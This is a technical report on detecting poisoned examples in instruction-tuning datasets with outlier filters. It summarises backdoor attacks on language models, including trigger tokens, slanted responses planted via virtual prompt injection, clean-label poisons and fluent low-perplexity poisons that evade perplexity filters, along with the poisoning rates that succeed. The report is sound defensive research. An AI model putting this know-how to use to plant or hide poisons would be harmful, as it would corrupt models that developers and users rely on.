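# Outlier-based detection of poisoned examples in single-source and mixed instruction datasets

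## Instruction datasets, poisoned examples and outlier filters

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters training examples to change what a machine-learning model learns. Outlier filters, one family of defences, score every training example by how unusual it is and remove the most extreme ones. This report considers examples from instruction datasets, the collections of prompts and desired responses that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant.

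A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. After its first round of training, on a very large body of text, it can continue a passage but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on pairs of prompts and responses. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reproduces a pair in which the prompt asks for a more interesting version of the sentence "She left the party early", and the response is "Early, she left the party." Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make this response more probable after this prompt. After training on tens of thousands of pairs, the model is more likely to do what a user asks, even for prompts that the dataset does not contain.

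In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out that developers collect instruction data from many sources. For example, Google trained one model on more than a thousand open datasets, and OpenAI used prompts that users typed into its website. With as few as 100 poisoned examples, Wan and colleagues changed a model's behaviour on tasks they had not poisoned.

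### Single-source and mixed datasets

Much of the research on poisoned instruction data uses one dataset, Alpaca (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). Taori and colleagues started with 175 instruction-output pairs written by people and used them as examples to prompt OpenAI's model text-davinci-003, which generated about 52,000 distinct instructions with outputs for less than $500. The topics vary, but one model wrote all the responses, so they share its style. For instance, Taori and colleagues noticed that a model trained on the data gives shorter answers than ChatGPT, because text-davinci-003 wrote short ones. A dataset like this, produced by one process in one style, is a single-source dataset.

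Developers who publish their recipes now train on mixtures from many sources. The supervised mixture of *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented family of models, holds 939,344 prompts from 19 sources. The mixture for the instruction-following version of *Olmo 3* (2025) holds 2,152,112 prompts from 22 sources. The shares below are calculated from the prompt counts in the two papers, with some small categories merged so that the columns match.

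| Kind of task | Sources in the Tulu 3 mixture (prompts) | Share in Tulu 3 | Share in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Persona MATH (149,960), NuminaMath-TIR (64,312), OpenMathInstruct 2 (50,000), Persona GSM (49,980), Persona Algebra (20,000) | 35.6% | 12.5% |
| Chat and precise instruction following | WildChat (100,000), Persona IF (29,980), No Robots (9,500), OpenAssistant (7,132), hardcoded prompts (240) | 15.6% | 20.7% |
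| Code | Evol CodeAlpaca (107,276), Persona Python (34,999) | 15.1% | 15.3% |
| Safety and refusals | WildJailbreak (50,000), WildGuardMix (50,000), CoCoNot (10,983) | 11.8% | 5.1% |
| Knowledge, science and tables | FLAN v2 (89,982), SciRIFF (10,000), TableGPT (5,000) | 11.2% | 9.2% |
| Multilingual | Aya (100,000) | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| Logic puzzles and verifiable reasoning | none | 0% | 21.9% |
| Tool use | none | 0% | 10.6% |

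The sources differ in authorship as well as subject. In the Tulu 3 mixture, WildChat consists of real users' conversations with a model, paid experts wrote No Robots, volunteers wrote OpenAssistant, and language models generated the "persona" sets. The sources also differ in form. A tool-use example in Olmo 3 contains function definitions, calls to those functions written as Python code, and the returned output, sometimes over several rounds. The largest source in Tulu 3 has about 150,000 prompts, while the smallest has 24 hardcoded prompts that the developers repeated ten times each.

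This untidiness is worth tolerating because different sources can improve different skills. In trials on an earlier model, the Olmo 3 developers added one kind of data at a time to a base mix of 100,000 examples. Mathematics data raised the score on a mathematics benchmark from 6.6 to 14.2, and WildChat raised the score on a chat benchmark from 5.8 to 19.2. The mathematics data raised the average over all benchmarks only from 29.0 to 29.3, because other scores fell. A filter that removed most of one source could therefore make the model lose a particular skill with little change in the average.

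Other recent mixtures are at least as broad. The supervised data for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) ranges from mathematics and software engineering to role-playing, creative writing and safety. Alpaca is still used as one of nine sources in *AutoIndexer* (2026), whose mix is roughly 37% general instructions, 37% code and 11% mathematics.

### What is unusual about a poison

Many poisoned examples are meant to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Whether a filter can detect a poisoned example depends on which part of the example is unusual.

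The crudest trigger is a token added to the prompt. One of Kim and Lee's attacks, for example, puts the letters "cf" in the middle of an arithmetic question about a car's average speed. The letters look out of place to a reader, and a language model assigns them a very low probability at that position.

Other poisoned examples have a wrong or harmful response. Wan and colleagues describe a question about how often a Warsaw society awards a prize, where the true answer is "five years" and the poisoned answer is "James Bond", which is the trigger phrase. In Kim and Lee's version of the pair about the party, the response still contains the correct sentence but surrounds it with insults. A score based only on the prompt could miss both examples, because the problem is in the response or its fit with the prompt.

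Poisoned examples are hardest to see when the response is fluent and its slant is hidden. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained models on Alpaca data in which a few responses about a chosen topic leaned one way. With 52 such examples, 0.1% of the dataset, the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. At 1% of the dataset, negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, and the quality of answers to general instructions barely changed. Yan and colleagues read the resulting answers and found the bias hard to identify without outside references. Each poisoned example is a valid instruction-response pair in decent prose. If anything is unusual, it is a pattern across examples, which a filter that scores examples one at a time may miss.

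Real attacks combine these features, and a "cf" in the prompt usually comes with a bad response. Researchers also sort attacks by whether the response has been falsified. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) use "dirty-label" for attacks that alter both prompt and response, and "clean-label" for attacks that add a trigger to the prompt but leave a correct response unchanged. They argue that clean-label poisons may be harder to detect, because a human inspector or a statistical anomaly detector may readily flag a mismatched prompt and response. This is plausible, but they support it with reasoning, not measurements. Clean-label attacks also need more poisoned examples. In experiments on film and product reviews, they usually poisoned 5% of the positive reviews for a clean-label attack, but only 0.2% to 0.5% of the negative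 reviews for a dirty-label one. Slanted responses do not fit neatly into either category.

### A typical test on Alpaca

Kim and Lee's recent experiments follow the usual setup. They use four triggers: the token "cf", a fixed sentence about having watched a film, a fixed grammatical pattern, and the style of prompts rewritten by GPT-4o. They pair each trigger with each of two behaviours, insulting the user and refusing to answer, which makes eight attacks. Each attack poisons 20% of Alpaca, about 10,000 examples. Kim and Lee then fine-tune models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the poisoned data and test them on 218 instructions that span 29 skills, with GPT-4o as the judge.

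They report clean accuracy, the share of instructions without a trigger that the model follows properly, and attack success rate, how often the trained model shows the attacker's behaviour in tests, here by adding the trigger. For Llama2-7B and the insulting behaviour, the attack success rate was between 83.5% and 96.3%, depending on the trigger. When trained on clean Alpaca instead, the same model gave insulting answers to at most 1.4% of the triggered prompts.

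The attack success rate means little without that second measurement. For the refusing behaviour and the grammatical trigger, the model trained without poison already had an "attack success rate" of 33.0%, probably because the rewriting garbles some requests. A defence that lowered the poisoned model's rate to 33% on this test would have removed the whole effect of the attack.

Unlike an outlier filter, the defence that Kim and Lee propose leaves the poisons in the dataset. It adds the defender's own triggers, then trains the model further so that triggers in general lose their effect. In the main tests it brought every attack success rate below 4%. The most relevant part of their setting for outlier filters is the poisoning rate of 20%. Kim and Lee started from the 30% used in earlier work, thought it too conspicuous, and compared three rates on Qwen3-8B with the insulting behaviour. The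 "cf" trigger succeeded 12.8% of the time at a rate of 10%, 48.6% at 20%, and 46.8% at 30%, where clean accuracy also fell from 84.9% to 73.4%. So 20% suits an experimenter who wants attacks that work reliably. But it is also 200 times the smallest rate that Yan and colleagues used, and examples that make up a fifth of a dataset are hardly outliers in the ordinary sense.

### Score, threshold, removal, retraining

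Every outlier filter uses a scoring function $s$ that assigns a number to each example $z$. The defender chooses a threshold $\tau$, either as a fixed value or as a rank (such as the top 5% of scores), and removes every example with $s(z) > \tau$. The developer then trains a new model on the rest. A quality filter instead rates how good a response is. Yan and colleagues found quality-guided filtering effective against their own attack, but a response's quality does not determine how unusual it is.

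The filters differ mainly in $s$. Two of the common signals, training loss and perplexity, come from the same formula. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the average token loss is

$$L(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after everything before it. Perplexity is the exponential of this average:

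$$\mathrm{PPL}(x,y) = e^{L(x,y)}.$$

Perplexity is based on the average loss per token, so one unlikely token raises it less in a long text than in a short one. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69 and the perplexity is 2. Adding a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity to about 3.0 in a text of 20 other tokens, but only to about 2.1 in a text of 200.

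Perplexity is the exponential of the average token loss, so the two measures rank examples identically when computed with the same model on the same text. Perplexity and loss filters usually differ in the model, the text or both, so their rankings diverge. A perplexity filter typically scores text with an existing language model, often using the prompt alone or the prompt and response together. A loss filter scores the response with the model being trained on the dataset, so its scores change during training.

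The other two signals, embeddings and gradients, are vectors. An embedding represents a text, and similar texts have embeddings that lie close together. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss on an example changes with each model parameter, which determines the direction in which training on that example would push the model. A filter has to turn each vector into a score, for instance by measuring its distance from the vectors of other examples.

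Three rates describe how well the removal went. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of poisons that the filter removes. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it removes. Precision is the share of removed examples that are poisons. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $\varepsilon$ the share of poisons in the dataset, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\varepsilon}{r\varepsilon + f(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

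The poisoning rate strongly affects a filter's precision. On 52,000 examples, a filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% removes 9,360 poisons and 2,080 clean examples if 20% of the data is poisoned, a precision of 82%. If 0.1% is poisoned, the same filter removes about 47 poisons and 2,600 clean examples, a precision of under 2%. The poisoning rate also affects the choice of threshold. If 20% of the data is poisoned, a defender who always removes the 5% of examples with the highest scores can catch at most a quarter of the poisons, even if the scores rank every poison above every clean example.

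High recall does not guarantee that the attack fails, either. Yan and colleagues measured 44.5% negative answers about Biden with 520 poisons and 40% with 52. A filter that removed 90% of the 520 would leave 52, and if those were as potent as the average poison, the rate of negative answers would fall by only a few points. By contrast, halving the poisoning rate in Kim and Lee's "cf" attack from 20% to 10% removed most of its success. The evaluation should therefore include the last step of the scheme, retraining, and measure the attack success rate afterwards, because the filter is meant to reduce that rate and recall is only a proxy for it.

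Outlier-based detection assumes that clean examples resemble one another and that poisoned examples differ from them. Clean examples in Alpaca are fairly alike, but those in a mixed dataset are less so, which makes poisons harder to distinguish without any effort by the attacker. Two stray letters look odd in an English question but ordinary as a variable name in code. A refusal stands out among helpful answers, but the Tulu 3 mixture has some 111,000 prompts for safety and refusals. Rarity isn't a reliable sign of poisoning either, because the 240 hardcoded prompts make up 0.026% of that mixture, a smaller share than Yan and colleagues' 52 poisons had in Alpaca. A legitimate outlier is a clean example that scores as unusual because its kind is rare or different in the dataset. A threshold low enough to catch the poisons may also remove many legitimate outliers, and raising it to keep them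 may let the poisons through. The severity of this tradeoff depends on the signal used to score examples and on how the clean examples' scores are distributed.

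## Why mixing sources makes rare clean examples look like poisons

A filter with one threshold pools the scores of every source. Suppose that source $k$ supplies a share $w_k$ of the clean examples, and that its scores have the distribution $p_k(s)$, with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. The clean scores together then have the distribution

$$p(s) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(s), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

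Their mean is $\mu = \sum_k w_k \mu_k$. By the law of total variance, their variance has two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_k w_k \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2.$$

The left-hand sum is the average variance within a source. The right-hand sum comes from differences between the source means, and it is zero only if all the means are equal. If code tends to score higher than chat, the right-hand sum is positive even when the scores within each are as tightly packed as those in Alpaca.

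The extra term for two sources is $w(1-w)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2$, where $w$ is the share of the smaller one. If the means are four units apart, a source with a tenth of the data adds 1.44 to the variance, while a source with a thousandth of the data adds 0.016. The tiny source barely widens the distribution, yet nearly all of its examples lie far in the tail.

The wider spread of scores in a mixed dataset can hide poisons, because a score that would be extreme among chat examples is ordinary once the data includes code. Most examples from a small source can also fall beyond the threshold, even though they are clean.

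### An invented example

In an invented dataset of 50,000 examples, 1% (500) are poisons. Clean scores follow $N(0,1)$, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and poison scores follow $N(4,1)$. The filter removes every example that scores above 2.5. It catches 93% of the poisons (467 examples) and removes 0.62% of the clean data (307 examples), so its precision is about 60%.

Now suppose a tenth of the clean data, or 4,950 examples, is code whose scores follow $N(4,1)$. At the same threshold the filter still catches 467 poisons, but it also removes about 4,620 code examples and 277 others. Precision falls to about 9%, and the dataset loses 93% of its code. Raising the threshold to about 5.5 restores the false positive rate of 0.62%, but recall then falls to about 6%, or 31 poisons. No threshold gives a precision above 9.2% here, because code outnumbers poisons 9.9 to 1 at every score.

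A threshold based on the spread of the scores both misses poisons and removes clean code. Adding the code raises the mean of the clean scores from 0 to 0.4 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.56, so a cut-off 2.5 standard deviations above the mean moves from 2.5 to 4.3. At that cut-off, the filter catches 38% of the poisons and removes 38% of the code.

Assuming that code gets the same scores as the poisons is harsh. The table changes only the code's mean score and keeps the rest of the invented example the same.

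| Mean score of code | Code removed at threshold 2.5 | False positive rate at 2.5 | Precision at 2.5 | Recall if the false positive rate is held at 0.62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0% | 0.56% | 63% | 94% |
| 0 | 0.62% | 0.62% | 60% | 93% |
| 2 | 31% | 3.6% | 21% | 67% |
| 4 | 93% | 9.9% | 9% | 6% |

The clean scores have the same variance in the top and bottom rows, but the filter fails badly only in the bottom row. It removes high scores, so a source with unusually low scores doesn't hurt it as long as the threshold is fixed. (A threshold at 2.5 standard deviations would rise to 3.5 with code at −4, and recall would drop to 69%.) Variance is therefore a rough guide to the danger, and the number of clean examples that score as high as the poisons matters more.

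### Rare groups in real data

Legitimate examples can score about as high as planted ones. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) paired four harmful prompts with different kinds of response and measured the loss and the gradient norm in the output layer of Llama-3-8B. A fixed refusal used for every prompt had a loss of 6.74 and a gradient norm of 58.56, close to the 7.09 and 54.37 for an arbitrary fixed string. Safe responses written for the particular prompt had a loss of only 1.23 and a gradient norm of 7.34.

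Given these numbers, a filter based on loss or gradient size would have trouble telling a stock refusal from an attacker's stock phrase. But the numbers come from only four prompts, and the result depends on how the developers wrote their safety data. A fixed refusal that included an explanation scored in between, at 4.30 and 26.22. The safety prompts in the Tulu 3 mixture may not all have high-scoring responses.

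Some evidence also comes from datasets of images with text. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran their filter on poison-free sets of this kind, and it removed 5% to 10% of the examples in single-source sets but 20% of those in a mixed set.

A version of this problem arises in fairness research, where the rare examples are people. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) warns that a detector may flag members of minority groups much more often, because the majority largely defines what counts as normal. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) tested this with simulated data in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*. They created two groups of 1,000 points with the same share of true outliers, then deleted more and more of one group.

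The effect depended on the detector. An isolation forest, which scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest, flagged more of the shrinking group and produced more false positives there. The local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, missed more of the true outliers when they formed a cluster, because they no longer looked isolated as the normal points around them thinned out. Poisons that resemble one another could escape detection in a small source for the same reason.

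### When a trigger is just another feature

A better score might separate code from poisons in the invented example. But in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no detector can separate clean examples from poisons in general, because without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

Their examples come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto training images of cats and left the labels alone. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hat works as a trigger, but a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag it.

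The other example needs no attacker at training time. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make an ordinary model label the photograph "tennis ball". This is a backdoor by most definitions, even though the training set contains no poison to remove.

Natural triggers exist in text too. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined a film-review classifier trained without poisoned data. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed its classification of 90% of the test reviews. They found 315 natural backdoors in 56 downloaded models and attributed them mainly to the composition of the training data.

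Instruction datasets contain features of this kind on purpose. A stock refusal, for example, is a fixed behaviour that appears only when the prompt is harmful. Zhang and colleagues compared models trained to give a fixed refusal to harmful prompts with models trained to give a fixed, unrelated sentence instead. Both learned to produce their sentence almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, including on harmful prompts they had not seen. It would be hard to tell from how the models learned which sentence a developer wanted and which an attacker might have chosen.

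Since detection needs assumptions, Khaddaj and colleagues list the ones that existing defences make, often without stating them:

- Poisoned and clean examples separate in some internal representation of a model. An attacker who knows this can design poisons that do not separate.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch in an image. The hat is a trigger that breaks this rule.
- Training on poisons does not improve the model's accuracy on clean examples. Clean-label poisons can break this rule, because their labels are correct.
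- The clean data has features that occur in more examples than the attacker controls, and these features alone are enough for good accuracy. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic for real datasets, where many useful features occur in only a few examples.

Outlier filters on instruction data mostly apply something like the separation assumption to a score. In the invented example, the assumption fails because the defender added code to the dataset, not because the attacker did anything clever.

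### Is the backdoor the strongest feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature $\phi$ as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat". Let $f(z;S')$ be a measure of how well a model trained on the subset $S'$ does on an example $z$. For examples that have the feature, the average result after training on exactly $k$ other examples with it is

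$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z;S') \,\big|\, S' \text{ has exactly } k \text{ examples with } \phi,\; z \notin S'\big].$$

The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

Training on a photograph of a rare dog breed helps a model a lot with other photographs of that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, whereas one more photograph with grass in it changes little. The formal assumption is that the trigger, present in $p$ training examples, is stronger by some margin than every other feature that is also present in $p$ examples. Strength is compared at $k = \alpha p$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the dataset in each training subset.

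If an attack succeeds, $g$ must rise steeply somewhere between zero and $p$ poisons, because a model trained without poisons does not show the attacker's behaviour and a model trained with all $p$ shows it reliably. This assumption is therefore attractive, since a successful attack seems to guarantee it, but the argument does not establish where the rise happens or that natural features rise less steeply.

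Khaddaj and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with eight attack settings. For each setting, they trained 100,000 small models on random halves of the data to estimate the strengths. In seven settings, ranking examples by estimated strength placed a random poison above a random clean example at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, where 5% of the examples were poisons, the figure was only 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Half of the poisons were enough for the full effect, so one more added nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead of halves raised the figure to 99%.

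The practical filter, which approximates this ranking, removed the top 10% of examples (20% in the difficult setting). After retraining, accuracy on images with the trigger was 83% to 85% in every setting, up from as little as 11%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The assumption may not hold for a mixture such as Tulu 3, where small, distinctive features could be as strong as the trigger. A model is unlikely to guess the answers to the hardcoded prompts before training, but it can learn them quickly. A rare tool format or a stock refusal to an unusual kind of request could behave in the same way. The largest features are probably not a problem, because the comparison covers only features with as many examples as the trigger, and one more Python exercise among 100,000 teaches a model very little. CIFAR-10, with its ten classes of equal size, has few natural features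 that are both small and distinctive.

Some poisons may also be weak by this definition. In Yan and colleagues' attack on questions about Joe Biden, using ten times as many poisons barely raised the share of negative answers. An estimate made with half of the larger set could therefore miss the attack, as it did in the difficult CIFAR-10 setting. Smaller subsets might help, but the defender doesn't know in advance how small they should be.

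Khaddaj and colleagues argue that any natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer flagging the planted one. That is reasonable for someone who wants to find every way of manipulating a model, but less helpful to a developer who wants to keep the refusals and tool calls. The assumption that the planted trigger is the strongest feature seems plausible for a crude trigger with a fixed response, but much less plausible for slanted answers in a mixture full of small, distinctive sources. Training 100,000 models is also infeasible for language models of any substantial size, so a defender would need an estimate that takes much less compute.

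### What it costs to remove rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) gives a reason to think that a defender's false positives can matter even when they are only a few odd examples. He treats a classification dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as species of birds photographed from various angles. Their frequencies have a long tail, with a few common subpopulations and very many rare ones, so a dataset of $n$ examples contains many subpopulations that appear exactly once.

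Some of those single examples belong to subpopulations so rare that the model will probably never encounter them again. Others belong to subpopulations with a frequency of around $1/n$, which are individually rare but together make up a good part of future inputs. A learner cannot tell from a single example which kind it has, so it has to fit both kinds to benefit from the second.

Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the expected error:

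$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[m_1].$$

Here $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error that any learner could achieve, and $m_1$ is the number of examples appearing once that the trained model gets wrong. The factor $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. In his numerical example, the dataset has $n = 50{,}000$ examples from 50,000 subpopulations, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common subpopulation is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples appear once, and each one that the model fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to the error. A learner that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

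Feldman's bound for learners that cannot or do not memorise also applies to filtering followed by training, because the two steps together are a learning procedure. If the filter removes the only example of a subpopulation, the model usually has no other way to learn the answer for that subpopulation.

Experiments support the theory, though the size of the effect varies. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) measures how memorised an example is by how much more likely the model is to get it right when the training set includes it. On ImageNet, removing the most memorised 32% of examples lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random 32%. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety. Alpaca may be closer to MNIST in this respect and a mixed dataset closer to ImageNet, though this is only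 an analogy.

Average accuracy can also hide large losses on some examples. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang removed the training examples that strongly helped a model classify at least one test image. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, but accuracy on the 888 test images those examples had helped with fell from 72% to 45%.

The effect on text looks smaller, at least in simple tasks. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, trained a classifier on sentences from film reviews. Removing the 30% of examples with the highest memorisation scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for removing a random 30%. A defender worried about a backdoor might well accept that loss. Instruction datasets contain long responses instead of one of two labels, so neither the bound nor these numbers carry over directly.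 There is a hint of a similar difficulty in mixed instruction data. ZTE's NebulaL0 Post-Training Team (2026), in *NebulaExp-8B*, found that mathematics and code benefit from training data with opposite characteristics, so a single cut-off that suits one may hurt the other.

A developer need not keep every unusual example. Feldman's argument assumes that the observed label of a rare example is more likely to be right than any alternative, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that memorising errors may degrade a model when the data is very noisy. Precision therefore matters when deciding whether to remove flagged examples. If 60% of the removed examples are poisons, removal is easy to defend. At 9%, the filter discards about ten clean examples for each poison, and those clean examples are concentrated in the sources with the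 fewest substitutes.

### Scores on which the clean sources agree

The variance argument depends on how scores are distributed, so mixing sources that differ in subject, language and authorship does no harm if their scores have the same distribution. Equal means are not quite enough, because the distributions need to match in the upper tail, where the threshold lies. If the code in the invented example had a mean score of 0 but a standard deviation of 2, the filter would still remove 11% of it at a threshold of 2.5, and precision would fall from 60% to 37%.

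Scoring each example on its own does not guarantee that a detector will keep clean examples. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes each example's score from its gradient without comparing it with other examples, but then applies a single threshold to all the scores, so it would still remove examples from a clean source with high scores.

A detector can also handle differences between sources if it has enough information to tell the sources apart. When Ding and colleagues shifted the mean of one simulated group on the features that reveal outliers, none of their four detectors performed worse, as long as other features kept the two groups well separated. Each point could then resemble others in its own group. A single pooled score discards this information, so per-source thresholds are worth considering.

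Developers sometimes make their sources more alike for reasons unrelated to security. *NebulaExp-8B* collected 3.84 million examples with responses from various models in different styles, then used two large Qwen models to write new responses to the prompts. This should reduce the differences between sources on any style-sensitive score, although code would still look different from chat. It should also overwrite many slanted or harmful responses, whatever their scores. Clean-label poisons could survive, because a new response leaves the trigger in the prompt.

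## Filters that use perplexity

Perplexity takes the least compute of the common signals, because the defender can score every example with an existing language model, called the reference model, without training anything. How well a perplexity filter works on mixed data depends on the reference model, which part of each example the filter scores, and the data the defender used to choose the cut-off.

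### Prompt, response or both

A stray "cf" raises the perplexity of a prompt, while the answer "James Bond" to a question about a prize raises the perplexity of the response given the prompt. Scoring the two together covers both cases, but not equally. If a prompt has $m$ tokens with average loss $L_x$, and its response has $T$ tokens with average loss $L_y$, then the perplexity of the whole text satisfies

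$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = \frac{m L_x + T L_y}{m+T}.$$

With a 20-token prompt and a 380-token response, the prompt gets 5% of the weight in the perplexity score, so a trigger there hardly affects it. Scoring the response without its prompt can miss a poisoned answer such as "James Bond", an ordinary phrase that is odd only as an answer to its prompt.

Perplexity also rises more for some kinds of oddity than for others. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 136.60, "This film is bad" 237.38 and "This film is goodd" 1044.97. The typo multiplies the score by almost eight, while reversing the meaning less than doubles it. All three scores are high, probably because four words give the model little context. One-line prompts and one-word answers may therefore rank near the top just because they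 are short.

Long texts have the opposite problem, since averaging hides a few strange tokens. One remedy is to average over short windows and use the highest result. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested this with ten-token windows, alongside ordinary perplexity, on gibberish that attackers add to a prompt to get past a chat model's safety training. These are user prompts, not training examples, but the false positives are still informative. The threshold was the highest score among a narrow set of harmful requests in plain English, so by design the filter let all of those through. It still rejected roughly one in ten ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a more varied, general test set for chat models.

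*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) reports similar trouble with GPT-2 on many kinds of ordinary prompt. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) sets its threshold on harmless emails and warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may have naturally high perplexity. The false positive rate set on emails therefore can't be used to predict the rate on Python code.

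### ONION, a filter for single words

A defender can also look for the strange word instead of the strange example. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, delete each word of a sentence in turn and measure how much the perplexity falls. If $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full sentence and $p_i$ the perplexity without word $i$, the word's suspicion score is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i.$$

ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, which the defender tunes on clean sentences. Qi and colleagues used GPT-2 as the reference model. They filtered the inputs to a text classifier that might contain a backdoor, so that the trigger never reached the classifier, and did not filter the training data. Across three datasets and several attacks, ONION lowered the attack success rate by up to 56 percentage points on average, and accuracy on clean text by about one point. It was less effective when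 the trigger was a whole sentence, probably because deleting one word of a fluent sentence doesn't make the rest more fluent. In one setting with film reviews, it lowered the success rate by 24 points for an inserted sentence and by 60 for an inserted rare word.

The word-level results are less favorable. In that setting, with a rare word as the trigger, Qi and colleagues found that ONION removed 76% of the trigger words, but 44% of the words it removed from poisoned sentences were normal. It also removed "soccer" from a clean sentence with a score of 86.90, slightly higher than the 86.88 it gave the trigger "mb" in another sentence.

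These counts also show roughly what would happen if a defender used ONION to discard whole training examples. ONION removed at least one word from 78% of the poisoned sentences and 29% of the clean ones. If 1% of a dataset were poisoned and the defender discarded every sentence with a removed word, fewer than 3% of the discarded sentences would be poisoned. The defender would presumably choose a stricter threshold, but the clean sentences here all came from film reviews, and the words removed by mistake were mostly rare.

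Mixed instruction data has many more such words. Variable names are hard to predict where they first appear, and so are chemical names, surnames from uncommon languages, and the particular numbers in arithmetic problems. Deleting any of them can lower the perplexity of the remaining text. Mistaken deletions would also do more damage. A film review without "soccer" is still a positive review, but an arithmetic problem without one of its numbers has no answer, and a program without a variable name doesn't run.

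Long texts are also a problem for ONION, because it needs a separate run of the model for every word and removing one word from a long text barely changes the perplexity. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION could not defend a classifier of full-length film reviews at all.

### Clean examples at the top of the ranking

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of perplexity as a filter for whole training examples. Their 50 poisoned examples made a sentiment classifier for film-review sentences more likely to label a sentence positive if it contained a chosen phrase, such as the title of a James Bond film. Many of the poisoned examples were not fluent English, which should make them easier for a perplexity filter to catch. Wallace and colleagues ranked all 6,970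 training sentences by their perplexity under GPT-2 and inspected them from the highest down.

The search found 18 of the 50 poisons in the first 622 sentences, about 9% of the data, averaged over three trigger phrases. A random search would find about a quarter as many. But the other 604 sentences were clean, so a defender who deleted all 622 would have a precision of 2.9% and leave 32 poisons in the data.

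Wallace and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to clean sentences with complicated language, such as one that begins "appropriately cynical social commentary aside". Even a dataset of single sentences about films, all from one source, therefore had hundreds of legitimate outliers. The experiment is old, and a stronger reference model might assign lower perplexity to elaborate prose. But it would not necessarily rank the poisons higher, because it can also assign lower perplexity to odd text.

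### Poisons at the bottom of the ranking

Many newer poisons are fluent text from a language model, and they can have lower perplexity than clean data. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues needed only 25 to 50 poisons among 10,000 training examples to teach a model to insert advertisements for an invented company into its answers. The dataset was mixed, with clean examples covering 20 tasks from a large collection of language datasets, but it lacked the code and long conversations of a mixture like Tulu 3. With Google's Gemma2-27B as the reference model, the poisoned responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the clean ones, so a filter that removes high-perplexity examples would start with the clean data.

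Some of this gap probably comes from the choice of reference model. Chaudhari and colleagues also used Gemma2-27B to write the poisoned responses, and a model's own text tends to be probable under that model. The gap might be smaller with a different reference model or a different clean dataset. For example, one model wrote every response in Alpaca, and those responses may also have low perplexity.

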